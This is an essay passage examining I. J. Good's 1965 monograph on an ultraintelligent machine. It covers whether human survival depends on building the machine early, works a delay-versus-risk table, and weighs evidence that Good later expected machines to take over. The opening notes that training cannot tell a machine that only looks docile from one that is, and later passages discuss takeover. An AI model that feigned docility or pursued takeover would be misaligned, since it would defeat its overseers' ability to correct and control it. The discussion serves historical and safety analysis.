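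The machine's docility still depends on its training. An instructor can reward only the behaviour he sees, so a machine that has learned to look docile would receive the same rewards as one that is docile. A machine willing to tell us how to keep it under control might also not know how, just as honest people may not know how to keep themselves from changing their minds.

### Whether survival depends on the machine

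Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of the machine, yet two pages later he admits that he is uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative. These claims are compatible, because the machine could be necessary for human survival without guaranteeing it.

The word "early" is harder to defend, because it rules out waiting until people know how to make the machine safe. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Suppose a machine built now has a 50 per cent chance of turning out well. If it turns out well, it ends all other risks, and if it turns out badly, people die out. The table shows how much a ten-year delay would have to improve the machine's chances of turning out well to justify the risk that people die out before it is built.

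| Yearly risk of extinction without the machine | Chance of surviving the ten years | Chance of a good outcome needed after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 1% | 90% | about 55% |
| 5% | 60% | about 84% |

If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, almost any progress on control would justify waiting, but if it is 5 per cent, people should probably build the machine soon. Good must have thought the yearly risk was high, or that waiting would teach people little about control. The dates make the first explanation more likely. He gave the earliest of the talks behind the monograph in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and finished the first draft the following April. He doesn't mention nuclear war in his introduction, although he hopes the machines will solve the problems that "microbes and men" have created.

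He also left open what would make the value negative. His example was people becoming redundant, which isn't the same as dying out. People could live comfortably while machines did everything that mattered, and some would count this as a good outcome. He listed other ethical problems, including whether the machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it when it became obsolete. If the machine can suffer, serving human beings can't be the only aim that matters.

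Late in life, Good apparently changed his mind about the opening sentence. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat quotes a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. In it, Good repeats the sentence about survival, places it in the Cold War, and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thinks international competition means that people, whom he calls lemmings, can't prevent the machines from taking over.

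The evidence for this is thinner than its frequent repetition suggests. Good submitted the note for the ceremony, but nobody read it aloud, and Barrat got his copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. She had already told him that Good had changed his mind, though she may have been remembering the same note. The two sentences the note quotes from the monograph, about survival and about people building the machine in their own image, match the 1965 text. This supports the accuracy of that part of the copy but can't confirm the new sentence about extinction. Still, there is no obvious reason to doubt Barrat, and Good had written about extermination in 1959, so the opinion is not out of character.

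If the quotation is accurate, Good changed his mind less than it suggests. He had always thought extinction possible, and in 1998 he only "suspects" it, whereas in 1965 he had stated his claim about survival as a fact. But he had lost his confidence in an arrangement between nations. In 1962 he expected the American and Russian machines to settle their differences at a summit, but by 1998 he thought competition between countries would stop anyone from holding back. His corrected sentence would make extinction depend on building the machine early, which implies that people could avoid it by waiting, though he evidently didn't believe they would.
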